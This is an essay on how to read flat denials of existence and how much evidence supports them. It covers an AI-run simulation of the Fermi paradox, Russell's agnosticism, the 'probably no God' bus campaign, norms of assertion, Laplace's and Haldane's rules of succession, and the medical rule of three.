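Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote *Where is everybody?* (2026) for Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Claude simulated two million universes with randomly chosen values for the unknowns, sorted them under seven explanations of the silence, and kept those that fit the evidence. Taking the evidence into account raised the probability that we are alone from 47% to 73%.

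Almost all of that change comes from nearly ruling out universes in which someone has settled the Milky Way in a way that we could not miss. These universes held 36% of the probability before the evidence and less than 1% after it. Subtracting 36 from 100 leaves 64, and 47 is 73% of 64. Sixty years of radio silence hardly matter, much as in the analysis by Sandberg and colleagues.

The result is well short of their 99.6% partly because Claude gives more probability to civilisations that exist but stay at home. The model assigns a 15% prior probability to a barrier that stops every civilisation from spreading, and the posterior probability that "they never left home" is 16%. Hart's argument about exceptions can't exclude such a barrier because it would be a common cause affecting every civilisation.

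Claude also reran the analysis 400 times, varying the assumptions at random. The typical result was 56%, and nine in ten fell between 26% and 78%. The assumptions behind other well-known views give results from 13% to 94%. So 73% is the credence of someone who shares Claude's starting assumptions, which Claude says lean towards an empty galaxy. We may never be able to check this figure against the truth, a problem discussed in "Sure and wrong: scoring stated probabilities".

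The probability that we are alone depends most on what we infer from our own existence. If we follow Bunn and infer nothing, it is 73%. If each of us instead reasons as one person picked at random from all the people in all civilisations, it falls to 54%. If we reason that a universe with more civilisations like ours is more likely to be the real one, it falls below 1%. Philosophers still disagree about which approach is correct, and telescope observations won't settle the question.

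The wording also changes the number, though by less. The 73% is for "no other civilisation has ever arisen in the Milky Way, and none is on its way from another galaxy". Without the second half, the probability is 78%. The extra five points come from universes in which no other civilisation arose in our galaxy but settlers from another one are travelling towards us or have already arrived. If they have already arrived, "there are no aliens in the galaxy" is false even though none arose here.

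## "There's probably no God": reading a flat denial

Few people who deny that something exists give a probability, so a hearer usually has to judge from the words how sure the speaker is. The words can be a poor guide. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, used both "agnostic" and "atheist" for the same opinion about God.

### Russell's two answers

In *Am I An Atheist Or An Agnostic?*, Russell said he never knew which to call himself when asked his religion. To an audience of philosophers he would say "agnostic", because he knew of no conclusive argument that there is no God. He thought he ought to say "atheist" to "the ordinary man in the street", because he considered the Christian God just as unlikely as Zeus and Hera. He couldn't prove that they don't exist either, but nobody takes them seriously.

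(Sources disagree about when he gave this talk. WIST (2024), a collection of quotations, dates it to a Rationalist Press Association dinner on 20 May 1949 and its first printing to that July. The anthology *Voices of Unbelief*, which reprinted Russell's *Am I an Atheist or an Agnostic?* in 2012, gives 1947. The earlier date may come from a mix-up with another talk. BRACERS (2015), the catalogue of Russell's letters, records that he broadcast "The Faith of a Rationalist" on 20 May 1947, two years earlier to the day. 1949 looks right.)

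Russell's credence was the same whether he called himself an atheist or an agnostic, but his listeners would draw different conclusions from the two words. In *What is an Agnostic?*, Russell describes an atheist as someone who holds that we can know there is no God, so a philosopher who heard "atheist" would credit him with a proof he didn't have. An ordinary listener who heard "agnostic" might suppose he was undecided. When the BBC proposed to introduce him as a "philosophical atheist", Russell (1947) wrote back that this was "a little too definite" and asked for "agnostic" instead.

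He also told the rationalists that some things are so probable that in practice it isn't worth remembering that they are not certain, "except when it comes to questions of persecution". Anyone about to burn a man at the stake for his opinion should remember that the man may be right. A small chance of being wrong can therefore be ignored on a prison form, but not when a life depends on it.

In March 1958 a Mr Major wrote to ask Russell whether he was an atheist or an agnostic. Russell (1958) replied that he was an agnostic by a philosophical standard strict enough to doubt that material objects exist, but that "for all practical purposes" he was an atheist. Nobody can prove that no china teapot is orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, he wrote, but nobody thinks it likely enough to take into account in practice, and he thought the Christian God just as unlikely.

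Russell had first used the teapot six years earlier, in *Is There a God?* (1952), an article that the London magazine *Illustrated* commissioned but never printed. There he used it to argue a different point, that believers have to prove religious doctrines, rather than sceptics having to disprove them. If he claimed that there was such a teapot, too small for any telescope to see, nobody could disprove it, but it would be nonsense to say that nobody may therefore doubt it.

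The teapot is too small to see, so the probability of detecting it is zero, and astronomers' failure to see it is no evidence against it. A very low credence in the teapot has to come entirely from the prior, which is low because nobody in 1952 could have put a teapot there and china doesn't form in space by itself.

A believer can fairly reply that people have offered arguments for God and none for the teapot. Russell knew this, and most of the 1952 article consists of his objections to those arguments. The teapot example shows that a denial can be reasonable without a disproof, but not that God is as improbable as a teapot. A reader who finds one of the arguments for God convincing has no reason to accept the comparison.

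The Freethinker's *Atheism versus Agnosticism* (1949) quotes a correspondent who called "there is no god" a "completely illogical proposition", because only an omniscient being could search the universe well enough to find out. By the same argument, it would be illogical to deny that Russell's teapot exists, but the correspondent presumably would not have said so.

"God", like "alien", can be defined broadly or narrowly. Russell argued that if an all-powerful Creator exists, he must be wicked to a "scarcely conceivable" degree, since he gives thousands of people cancer every year. That counts as evidence against a Creator who is both all-powerful and loving. But some theologians believe in a God of limited power who is doing his best in difficult circumstances. Russell said only that he couldn't prove this view false and saw no positive reason for it. So "there is no God" is easier to support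 if "God" means only an all-powerful, loving Creator than if it also includes a God of limited power.

### The word on the bus

In June 2008 the comedy writer Ariane Sherine wrote an article about Christian advertisements on London buses that listed a website saying non-Christians would burn in hell forever. She suggested that atheists pay for a reassuring reply. Humanists UK, one of the organisers, says in *Atheist Bus Campaign* that the campaign hoped to raise £5,500 and raised over £150,000. In January 2009 buses across Britain began to carry the slogan "There's probably no God. Now stop worrying and enjoy your life."

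Accounts conflict on how "probably" got into the slogan. CBS News' *Christians Complain About Ads That Say "There's Probably No God"* reports that the organisers wanted "There is no god" and that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), Britain's advertising regulator, forced them to change it because nobody can be 100% certain. Humanists UK says that a different body, the Committee of Advertising Practice, only advised the campaign that "probably" would make the slogan less likely to cause offence and so to breach the advertising code. Sherine herself thought the word made the slogan more accurate, because nobody can prove that God doesn't exist, and also more light-hearted. A Danish lager had already been advertised for years as "probably the best lager in the world". Beliefnet quotes a report from the launch in which the organisers said they didn't want to be dogmatic in the way that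 many religious leaders are.

"Forced" is probably too strong. The slogan already contained "probably" when fundraising began in October 2008, well before the buses ran, and an advertiser who is advised about causing offence can still choose to take the risk.

Richard Dawkins, the biologist who wrote *The God Delusion* and helped pay for the campaign, wanted a stronger slogan. Aitkenhead (2009), in *Science is losing to religion*, reports that he preferred "There is almost certainly no God". At the launch, according to the report Beliefnet quotes, he said he would rather have left out "probably", and that God was about as likely as the tooth fairy. The philosopher A. C. Grayling also objected to "probably", because he thought atheists could be certain.

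Dawkins and Grayling could both have been satisfied with "There's no God", without the "probably", but they would have meant different things by it. Dawkins had written in *The God Delusion* that reason alone could not bring anyone to "total conviction" that a thing doesn't exist, and Sherine cites that passage in defence of her wording. A passenger reading the flat sentence at a bus stop could not have told whether it expressed Dawkins's very high credence or Grayling's certainty.

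People disagreed even about the version with "probably" in it. Religion News Service reports that Ron Heather, a Christian bus driver in Southampton, refused to drive a bus carrying the slogan because of "the starkness of this advert which implied there was no God". Others thought the hedge conceded too much. Theos' *Religious think tank welcomes launch of atheist buses* (2009) compares the slogan to telling people they have "probably" remembered to lock their door, which makes them wonder whether they have.

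Theos relies on a real feature of conversation. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, a speaker who says "probably" suggests that she can't say anything stronger. But Sherine admitted that "almost certainly" was closer to what most atheists believe, and that she chose "probably" because it was shorter and catchier. Anyone who applied Grice's maxim strictly to the slogan would therefore have underestimated how confident atheists are.

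The ASA received 326 complaints within about two weeks. Some called the slogan offensive, and others said the advertiser couldn't substantiate the claim that God probably doesn't exist. WWRN's *Case closed on atheist bus campaign* reports that the ASA found that the slogan expressed the advertiser's opinion, was "not capable of objective substantiation", and was unlikely to mislead people or cause serious or widespread offence. The ASA closed the case without an investigation. (ASA's *Countdown to our 50th anniversary 2009* says it "did not uphold" the complaints, which makes it sound as if it had investigated them.) The ASA took no position on whether there is probably no God, or on whether "probably" was the right word.

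The Christian Party answered with buses saying "There definitely is a God". Clarke (2010), in *'Definitely a God' poster tops complaints list*, reports that this slogan drew 1,204 complaints, the most of any advertisement in 2009, while the atheist slogan came sixth with 392. This threefold difference can't be attributed to "definitely" and "probably" alone, because the slogans also differed in what they asserted, who was likely to be annoyed, and how much publicity came before them, and organised groups can send complaints in bulk. The ASA made no ruling on "definitely", because political parties' campaigns are outside its remit.

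### How sure must a believer be?

If flat denials can express less than certainty, the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, offers a simple account of how much less. It holds that to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold, such as 90%. With that threshold, someone who says "there's no God" and means it would have a credence above 90% that there is none.

Denials of existence bring out an awkward consequence of the thesis. Suppose someone considers a hundred gods, no two of which could both exist, and gives each a credence of 0.5%. On the Lockean thesis, she believes of each god that it doesn't exist, since her credence in that denial is 99.5%. But because at most one of them can exist, the chances add up, and her credence that one exists is 50%. So she believes each individual denial but has no opinion on whether any of the gods exists. Similarly, a person can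 be nearly sure of each star that it has no aliens and still think that aliens exist somewhere.

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that everyday belief is much weaker than a 90% threshold suggests. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, summarise their case with an example in which John is bringing a takeaway, and Liam thinks it 55% likely to be Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. If someone asks Liam what he thinks John will bring, he can reasonably answer "I think he'll bring Indian". It would be strange for him to say "he'll probably bring Indian, but it's not as if I think he will".

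Belief may sometimes require even less than 50% confidence. Suppose Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Asked who will win, many people would say "I think Claire will", though her chance is only 25%. Mandelkern and Dorst grant that some readers doubt this example. A fixed threshold can't explain that answer without also allowing contradictory beliefs, because any threshold low enough to allow "Claire will win" at 25% also allows "Claire won't win" at 75%.

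### Saying it flatly

Hawthorne and his colleagues thought that saying something outright takes more than believing it. Mandelkern and Dorst argue instead that people may assert whatever they believe in this weak sense, which sometimes includes things they don't know, aren't sure of, or even think less likely than not.

Much of their evidence comes from ordinary exchanges. When someone asks "What do you think will happen in the election?", "Joe will win" is a normal reply, even when everyone present knows that nobody can be sure. The way people report speech also supports their view. If Liam says "John will bring Indian", a listener can tell others that Liam thinks so, but it would be odd to tell them, on that basis alone, that Liam is certain. Likewise, if a person says "there's no God", a listener can report that the person thinks there is no God, but would need to ask more before reporting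 certainty.

They explain this as a trade-off speakers make between accuracy and informativeness. "John will bring something" is certain to be true, but it doesn't help anyone choose the wine. How far a speaker should go beyond what is certain depends on how much it would matter to be wrong.

A scoring game with invented points shows how this works. A false answer earns nothing. A true answer earns 1 point, multiplied by m once for each possibility it rules out. A bold speaker, who cares a lot about being informative, has an m of 2, and a cautious one has an m of 1.1. The table gives the average points each answer would earn.

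| Liam's answer | Chance of being true | Bold (m = 2) | Cautious (m = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something" | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Anything but Italian" | 95% | 1.90 | 1.05 |
| "Indian or Chinese" | 80% | 3.20 | 0.97 |
| "Indian" | 55% | 4.40 | 0.73 |

The bold speaker says "Indian" and the cautious one says "anything but Italian", though both have the same credences. The game also explains why people pick Claire, since naming her rules out 1,500 other people, while "not Claire" rules out only her.

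"Is there a God?" has only two answers, so "no" can rule out only one possibility. The expected score for saying "no" is m times the chance that it is true, while saying nothing definite scores 1 point, so "no" is worth saying when that chance is above 1/m. This threshold is 50% for the bold speaker and about 91% for the cautious one. On a yes-or-no question, the trade-off gives the same result as a Lockean threshold, except that the threshold moves with the speaker's caution.

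If Mandelkern and Dorst are right, a hearer can't reliably translate every flat denial into "at least 95%". On their view, a person chatting over dinner might say "there are no aliens in the galaxy" with 60% confidence, while a person giving evidence to a parliamentary committee would need far more. A charitable hearer who assumes 95% may credit the dinner guest with more confidence than she has.

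The sentence's meaning doesn't change, however. Mandelkern and Dorst deny that "Joe will win" is short for "Joe will probably win", because "I think Joe will win, but I don't know" is fine and "Joe will win, but I don't know" is not. If Joe loses, anyone who said he would win was wrong, even if they weren't very confident. Similarly, someone who says "there are no aliens in the galaxy" with 95% confidence may be reasonable, but what she says is false if there is an alien in the galaxy.

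### The case for a stricter rule

Many philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold instead that people should assert only what they know. This knowledge norm explains why "How do you know?" is such a natural reply to a flat statement, since the question presupposes that the speaker does know.

It also fits a common reaction to lotteries. Miriam has one ticket out of 2,000, so her chance of losing is 99.95%. If someone who knows only the odds tells her before the draw "your ticket will lose", she can object that they don't know that. Yet people readily repeat a football score from a newspaper that gets one score in a thousand wrong, though their credence should be only 99.9%. If assertion required only a high enough credence, the statement about the ticket would be the better of the two. The difference seems to be that the newspaper's report depends on what happened in the match,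 whereas the odds would be the same whether or not Miriam's ticket was going to win.

Many flat denials of aliens fail by that standard, however high the speaker's credence, because they rest on a general argument about how rare life must be and not on any sign that the galaxy is empty. The standard doesn't easily explain the teapot, because nobody has looked for it and yet "there is no teapot orbiting between the Earth and Mars" sounds fine. One likely reason it differs from the lottery case is that some ticket has to win, and Miriam's has as good a chance as any other, whereas nothing guarantees that there is a teapot in space at all.

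Mandelkern and Dorst reply with a version of the lottery in which the flat statement sounds fine. Miriam says she won't be saving for retirement this year because she has entered the lottery, and Lucy tells her, "That's nuts. You're not going to win the lottery!" Miriam can still answer "you don't know that", but she could say the same about almost any claim. A woman who says her car is parked around the corner can't rule out that somebody has stolen it, but she is still right to say so.

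Their most persuasive example is a game show. A contestant admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. The host tells her to guess, and she says "The war started in 1760." (It started in 1756.) She does nothing wrong by saying this, even though she has just admitted she doesn't know. But she can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did."

The knowledge norm could explain why that last sentence is so bad, but it doesn't explain why "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" is bad too, since people can know things while admitting a tiny chance of error. Mandelkern and Dorst argue that if such sentences are bad because they break the rule for assertion, the rule must require absolute certainty, and then hardly anyone could properly say where the car is. They suggest that a speaker only has to act as if certain while making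 the statement, and may admit doubts in the next sentence. They call this rule "deeply puzzling" and don't claim to know why it would exist.

It does describe how Russell talked. "There's no God. Of course, I can't prove it" sounds like something he might have said on any ordinary day, while "There's no God, but there's a small chance that there is one" sounds confused.

The two sides disagree partly about which sentences count as assertions. Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that predictions and guesses aren't assertions and follow looser rules, and most of the examples in *Assertion is Weak* are predictions or guesses. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that nobody has found a way to separate them from assertions without assuming the stricter rule. They seem right that flat sentences don't always require knowledge. But on their own theory, context sets the standard, and nobody had asked the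 bus campaign to guess. An unprompted "There's no God" on the side of a bus would naturally have suggested more than a best guess, which gave the organisers one good reason to hedge.

### Loose talk and limited domains

In loose talk, the speaker's words aren't literally true. People say "John is six feet tall" when he is slightly shorter, and nobody minds unless he is applying for a job with a height requirement. Loose talk differs from weak assertion because, as Mandelkern and Dorst point out, the loose speaker knows that the sentence is literally false. An atheist who says "There is no God" and admits to some doubt is not admitting that the sentence is false.

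Loose talk is more useful for explaining the word "certain". A person who says "I'm certain there are no aliens" may have a credence of 99.9% and be rounding up. Russell defends this kind of rounding when he remarks that some things are so probable that their uncertainty isn't worth remembering, but he makes an exception for persecution, where the rounding should stop.

People also leave out limits that they expect the hearer to supply. "There's no milk" usually means that there is none in the fridge, so milk in the shops doesn't make it false. "There are no aliens" may mean that none have visited the Earth, in which case finding a civilisation 20,000 light-years away wouldn't make the speaker wrong. Because an unstated limit changes what she claimed, it is a stronger defence than weak assertion, but it is also easier to invent afterwards.

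### When charity covers for an overclaim

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a way of exploiting this after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was pleasant, productive land that was hard to defend, and the motte was a dull but secure fortified mound beside it. The speaker makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats to a modest one (the motte) when somebody challenges it, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has left. A charitable hearer makes the retreat easy by offering the modest reading before the speaker asks for it.

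A speaker can honestly retreat from a bold claim to a weaker one. People overstate things and then correct themselves, and arguing would be useless if they couldn't. The retreat is a motte and bailey when the same speaker goes on drawing conclusions that only the bold claim supports. Sherine's "probably" and Grayling's certainty were the views of two people in one campaign, so neither has to answer for the other's view.

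Arithmetic can sometimes show how confident a speaker must be for their conclusion to follow. Suppose someone says there are no aliens in the galaxy, admits when questioned that "I only mean it's 95% likely", and then calls a new radio search a waste of money. Suppose the search costs £10 million and has a 10% chance of finding aliens if they exist, and that finding them would be worth £10 billion. With a 5% chance that they exist, the search is worth an average of 5% × 10% × £10 billion, or £50 million, which is five times its cost. It is a waste only if the chance of aliens is below 1%, so the speaker's conclusion requires more than 99% confidence that there are none, although they defended only 95%.

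The bus slogan has a similar gap, because its second sentence relies on more than its first one says. "Now stop worrying" was addressed to people who had read that they would burn forever, and "there's probably no God" isn't much comfort against that. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a God, and a one in a hundred chance that such a God would burn unbelievers, faces a one in a thousand chance of endless torture, which seems worth some worry. Theos's remark about the door works for the same reason, since people who have only probably locked it go back and check. The advice makes more sense if there is "almost certainly" no God, which Sherine said is what most atheists believe, although it still depends on how small the remaining chance is. The slogan is hardly a trick, since she said openly that she had picked the weaker word for its sound.

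Believers can make the same move in the other direction. They can defend the modest claim that nobody has disproved God, which almost everyone accepts, and then treat it as a reason to think that God quite likely exists, or that doubting it is arrogant. Russell invented the teapot to expose this move.

### Asking the speaker

If the speaker is available, the hearer can ask what she means instead of choosing a reading. It is best to settle the domain before discussing how sure she is, because otherwise she may give a probability for one claim and defend it as though it belonged to another.

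The next step is to ask what odds she would accept. A credence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so someone with that credence should think it fair to risk £19 to win £1. Real bets on such questions don't work well, because the questions may never be settled and many people dislike gambling even at good odds. To avoid both problems, she can instead imagine that someone will reveal the truth tomorrow and that she can choose between two tickets for the same £100 prize. One pays if there are no aliens, and the other pays if she draws a white ball from a bag of 100 balls, 90 of them white. If she prefers the ticket about aliens, her credence is above 90%. Her credence is the proportion of white balls at which she doesn't care which ticket she gets. Some people will manage only a range, but that is still much better than guessing from "probably" or "surely", which different people use for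 very different numbers (see "Iraq has weapons of mass destruction").

After that, the hearer should hold her to the answer. She may change it, but she has to say so, and her conclusions have to follow from the number she gave.

Suppose Nora says, "There are no aliens in the galaxy", and Sam replies, "You can't know that." He then asks what she means by aliens. She says she means civilisations that exist now in the Milky Way, and that she has no opinion about microbes. He offers her the two tickets, and she has no preference between them when the bag has 95 white balls. Sam's objection was fair as a criticism of her wording but not of her opinion, since she never thought she knew in the sense he meant. He may still think 95% is too high, and now they can argue about that. When Nora adds that the new radio search is a waste of money, Sam goes through the sum above with her. She can withdraw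 the remark, dispute his figures for the search, or admit that her probability is really above 99%. If she just repeats that there are no aliens, she has gone back to the bailey.

Now suppose Nora means the same thing by "aliens" but says she is certain. She prefers the ticket about aliens even when the bag holds a million balls and only one isn't white. More bags won't help, so Sam asks what would change her mind, which is a good question for anyone who claims certainty. When someone asked Russell what could convince him that God exists, he described a voice from the sky that correctly predicted everything that would happen to him over the next 24 hours, including some very improbable events. He said even that might perhaps convince him only of "some superhuman intelligence", but his answer shows that he had not ruled out God's existence.

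Sam describes a radio signal from a nearby star that counts through the prime numbers and that observatories on every continent have confirmed. If Nora says this would leave her undecided, she isn't literally certain, and Sam can estimate her credence from her answer. Suppose she agrees that such a signal is a million times more probable if there are aliens than if there are none. To end at even odds, she must have started at odds of one to a million, a credence of about 0.0001% in aliens. She was rounding when she said "certain", and Sam can ask what justifies a figure that low.

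But Nora may say she would blame any such signal on a hoax or a fault, whatever the observatories reported and however long it lasted. Then she does mean certainty, and "you can't know that" is the right objection. (Whether anyone may give a claim a credence of exactly zero is a question for "The collider will not destroy the Earth".) Sam has no reason to read her claim as 95%, because she has just rejected that reading. He can instead ask for her evidence, since even the strongest update by Sandberg and colleagues stopped at 99.6%.

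## "All swans are white": what repeated observation supports

In January 1697 a Dutch expedition under Willem de Vlamingh went up a river near what is now Perth, on the west coast of Australia, and found black swans. Europeans had long assumed that swans are white. The Roman poet Juvenal, complaining that perfect wives don't exist, had compared such a wife to a black swan.

People who said "all swans are white" meant adult swans. Taken literally, the claim was false even where they lived, because most cygnets are grey. They had seen a great many white adults and none of any other colour. One black swan was enough to refute the claim, but it is harder to say how much all the white ones had supported it.

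### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose a traveller has seen n swans, all of them white, and knows nothing else about the colour of swans. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 1770s how likely the next one is to be white as well. His answer, the rule of succession, is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule depends on a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ, the share of swans that are white, as equally likely between 0 and 1 before any swans are observed. We can model this by drawing θ as a random number between 0 and 1, then drawing another random number for each swan and making the swan white if its number is below θ. Each swan is then white with probability θ.

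All n swans are white exactly when θ is the largest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number has the same chance of being the largest, so the probability that all n swans are white is 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, the probability that n + 1 swans are all white is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability that the next swan is white, given n white ones, which is Laplace's rule.

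After 1,000 white swans, the next is white with probability 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. By the same reasoning, after n white swans, the next k are all white with probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The probability that the next 1,000 swans are all white is therefore about 50%, and for the next million it is about 0.1%. This probability falls towards zero as k grows, so the probability that an endless series of swans is all white is zero, no matter how many white swans the traveller has already seen.

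Laplace's own example was the sunrise, and Zabell (1989) traces its history in *The Rule of Succession*. Laplace counted 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. People have mocked this ever since, usually omitting his next sentence, where he says the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. The rule measures only what repetition alone supports, which isn't much over long periods. The same formula gives a 56% probability that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

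The problem also arises when the number of swans is finite. The English philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that if there are N swans, and a random sample of n are all white, the probability that all N are white is (n + 1)/(N + 1). If the world has a million swans and the traveller sees 1,000, all white, the probability that every swan is white is 0.1%. To reach 90%, the traveller would have to see about 900,000 white swans.

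Zabell points out that this result comes from the prior. Someone who thinks every number of white swans from zero to a million is equally likely has already given "all million are white" a probability of about one in a million. Seeing a thousand white swans raises that to only about one in a thousand.

### Carnap and the next swan

Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work in England, accepted the result. He wrote in 1838 that no finite experience could make it at all probable that the future will always match the past. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap reached a similar conclusion in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), which uses "all swans are white" as one of its examples.

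Carnap wanted a logic for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He imagined every possible complete description of a universe and grouped together the descriptions in which the same number of things have each combination of properties. He gave each group the same prior probability and divided it equally among the descriptions in that group. With only one property, this is the same as Broad's prior. The probability of a universal law falls as the universe gets larger, and in an infinite universe it is zero no matter what anyone has observed.

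He admitted that this seems to conflict with the way scientists talk about "well-confirmed" laws, but explained that they are making a narrower claim than they seem to be. When an engineer calls the laws of mechanics very reliable, he means that this bridge won't be an exception, or perhaps that none of the bridges he builds in his life will be. He isn't offering to bet that the laws have no exception anywhere in space and time.

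Carnap therefore offered a different measure, qualified-instance confirmation. For "all swans are white", it is the probability that the next swan will be white. If the only properties considered are being a swan and being white, its value after 1,000 swans, all white, is 1,001/1,002, as in Laplace's rule. Carnap thought that a person could bet on the next swan without asking whether all swans are white, and that someone who did ask wouldn't bet that they all are.

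This is a charitable reading of "reliable law", and it may well be right about most engineers. But Carnap's own system doesn't support his suggestion that the engineer might mean all the bridges anyone will build in the next thousand years. If there are as many future cases as past ones, the probability of no exception is back to about one half.

The reading also doesn't help with "there are no aliens in the galaxy". Someone who believes that claim and someone who expects a hundred civilisations among 300 billion stars will both predict that the next star has none. Carnap's measure therefore gives them almost the same number, even though they disagree about the galaxy as a whole.

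### Giving the law a chance

The alternative is to change the prior. From 1919 onwards, the mathematicians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys argued that an exact law should have some probability before anyone collects evidence, separate from the probability assigned to the possible values of θ. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to turn this idea into a specific rule, in 1932.

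Suppose the traveller assigns a 10% probability to "all swans are white" and spreads the other 90% uniformly over θ. If the law is true, 1,000 swans in a row are certain to be white. If it is false, the probability of such a run is 1/1,001, as in the derivation above. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,001, so the prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1,001 to 9, and the probability of the law rises from 10% to 99.1%.

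The table shows how much depends on where the traveller starts.

| Prior on the law | Law after 1,000 white swans | Next 1,000 all white |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 50.1% |
| 1% | 91% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Haldane's rule makes a big difference to the next swan as well. With a prior of 50% on the law, the chance that the next swan is an exception is 1/(n + 2)², or about one in a million after 1,000 white swans. Laplace's rule puts it at about one in a thousand. (Haldane's printed formula for other priors has a mistake in it, which Wagenmakers and colleagues correct. As printed, it leaves a chance of an exception even for someone who is certain of the law.)

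In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed a system like Carnap's in which laws can have a positive probability, by giving some prior probability to the possibility that only a few kinds of thing exist. As long as every observed swan is white, further sightings make "all swans are white" more probable. The first black swan reduces that probability to zero, but "all swans are white or black" still has a positive probability, which later sightings can raise. *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (Holm, 2013) proposes a rule for correcting Carnap's method as uniform evidence comes in, which also gives laws a positive probability in an infinite universe.

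Zabell defends such a prior by arguing that zero isn't a neutral starting point. A person who gives the law a probability of zero is certain that there is a non-white swan somewhere, and few people who claim to know nothing about swans would say that. This seems a good argument for a prior above zero, but it doesn't show that the prior should be 10%. ("The collider will not destroy the Earth" discusses when a credence of exactly zero is ever reasonable.)

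The economist Francis Edgeworth remarked in 1922 that the initial probability must come from something other than the instances themselves. For swans, it could come from other birds. If a naturalist looked at many groups of closely related species and found that about one group in ten was the same colour everywhere, that would be a reason to start at 10%.

The 99.1% also depends on what the traveller thinks would happen if the law were false. Under a uniform prior over θ, most values of θ imply so many non-white swans that a run of 1,000 white ones would be extremely unlikely. Wagenmakers and colleagues also work out the case where, if the law is false, only about one swan in a thousand is expected to be non-white. The likelihood ratio then drops from 1,001 to 2, and a prior of 10% on the law rises only to 18%. A thousand white swans are therefore strong evidence against non-white swans being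 common, but only weak evidence against there being a few.

### Popper's objections

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected the whole approach, arguing in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a universal law has a probability of zero in an infinite universe, both before and after the evidence. Suppose there are infinitely many swans, each with the same probability, below 1, of being white. If the colour of one swan has no bearing on the colour of another, the probability that all of them are white is zero. Popper thought that assuming a connection between one swan and the next would be assuming what induction is supposed to establish.

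Popper's assumption that the swans have no bearing on one another is not neutral. Carnap had examined a prior of this kind, which makes every complete description of the universe equally likely. With this prior, the probability that the next swan is white is 1/2 whether the previous 100 were white or black. Carnap called the prior entirely inadequate, because anyone who used it would never learn from experience. Popper could accept this, since he denied that past instances make future ones more probable. People who don't deny that have no need to accept his conclusion that "all swans are white" has probability zero.

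Popper's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that scientists don't look for the most probable claims, because the less a claim says, the more probable it is. "Some swans are white" is far more probable than "all swans are white", and much less interesting. He wanted to judge a law by how severely people had tested it, meaning how hard they had looked in the places where it was most likely to fail. Neither Laplace's rule nor Haldane's takes account of how severe the tests were.

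### The rule of three

In medicine, people often need to know only how common an exception could be, not whether one exists. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives doctors a simple rule for this. If something hasn't happened in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

To see why, let p be the chance that the event happens in any one trial. The chance that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p gets larger. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is down to 5%:

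(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. For a 99.9% limit, the 3 becomes 6.9, because ln(0.001) is about −6.9.

A thousand white swans therefore put a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the share of swans that aren't white. If the share were any higher, a run of 1,000 white swans would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Strictly, this doesn't mean that someone should be 95% sure the share is below 0.3%, but with Laplace's uniform prior they should be about that sure. The posterior probability that the share exceeds p is then (1 − p)^(n + 1), which is the expression above with one extra trial.

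*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors, so it starts putting low-risk patients on ordinary wards while doctors rule out a heart attack. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%, so this record doesn't justify saying "there is no danger". To bring that upper limit down to one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 patients without an arrest, and no number of patients would bring it down to zero.

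In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember the rule when they read about an operation with no complications, or haven't yet had a disaster themselves. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can't rule out a complication rate of 6%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases, because the approximation is poor for small numbers. With ten cases, 3/n gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

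An upper limit is not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use 95% limits to be conservative may regret it when they put those limits into further calculations. If none of ten different complications has occurred in the hospital's 100 patients, each has a limit of 3%, and a cautious manager might add these up and plan for a total risk of 30%. But since no patient had any of the ten, the limit on the total risk is also 3%. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than conservative, which means putting what one already knows into the prior and using the whole posterior. The rule of three ignores what a cardiologist already knows about how often low-risk patients have cardiac arrests.

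### Forty planets without life

The rule also applies to stars. The search by Mason and colleagues included 288,315 catalogued stars. Three divided by that number is about one in 96,000, close to their limit of one in 100,000 for detectable transmitters.

Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, ask what astronomers could conclude if future telescopes examined dozens of Earth-like planets and found no sign of life. They simulated surveys of up to 100 planets and calculated 99.9% upper limits on the share that have life, or any other feature that a telescope could reliably confirm or exclude. Reaching a limit of 0.2 takes about 40 planets, and reaching 0.1 takes about 80.

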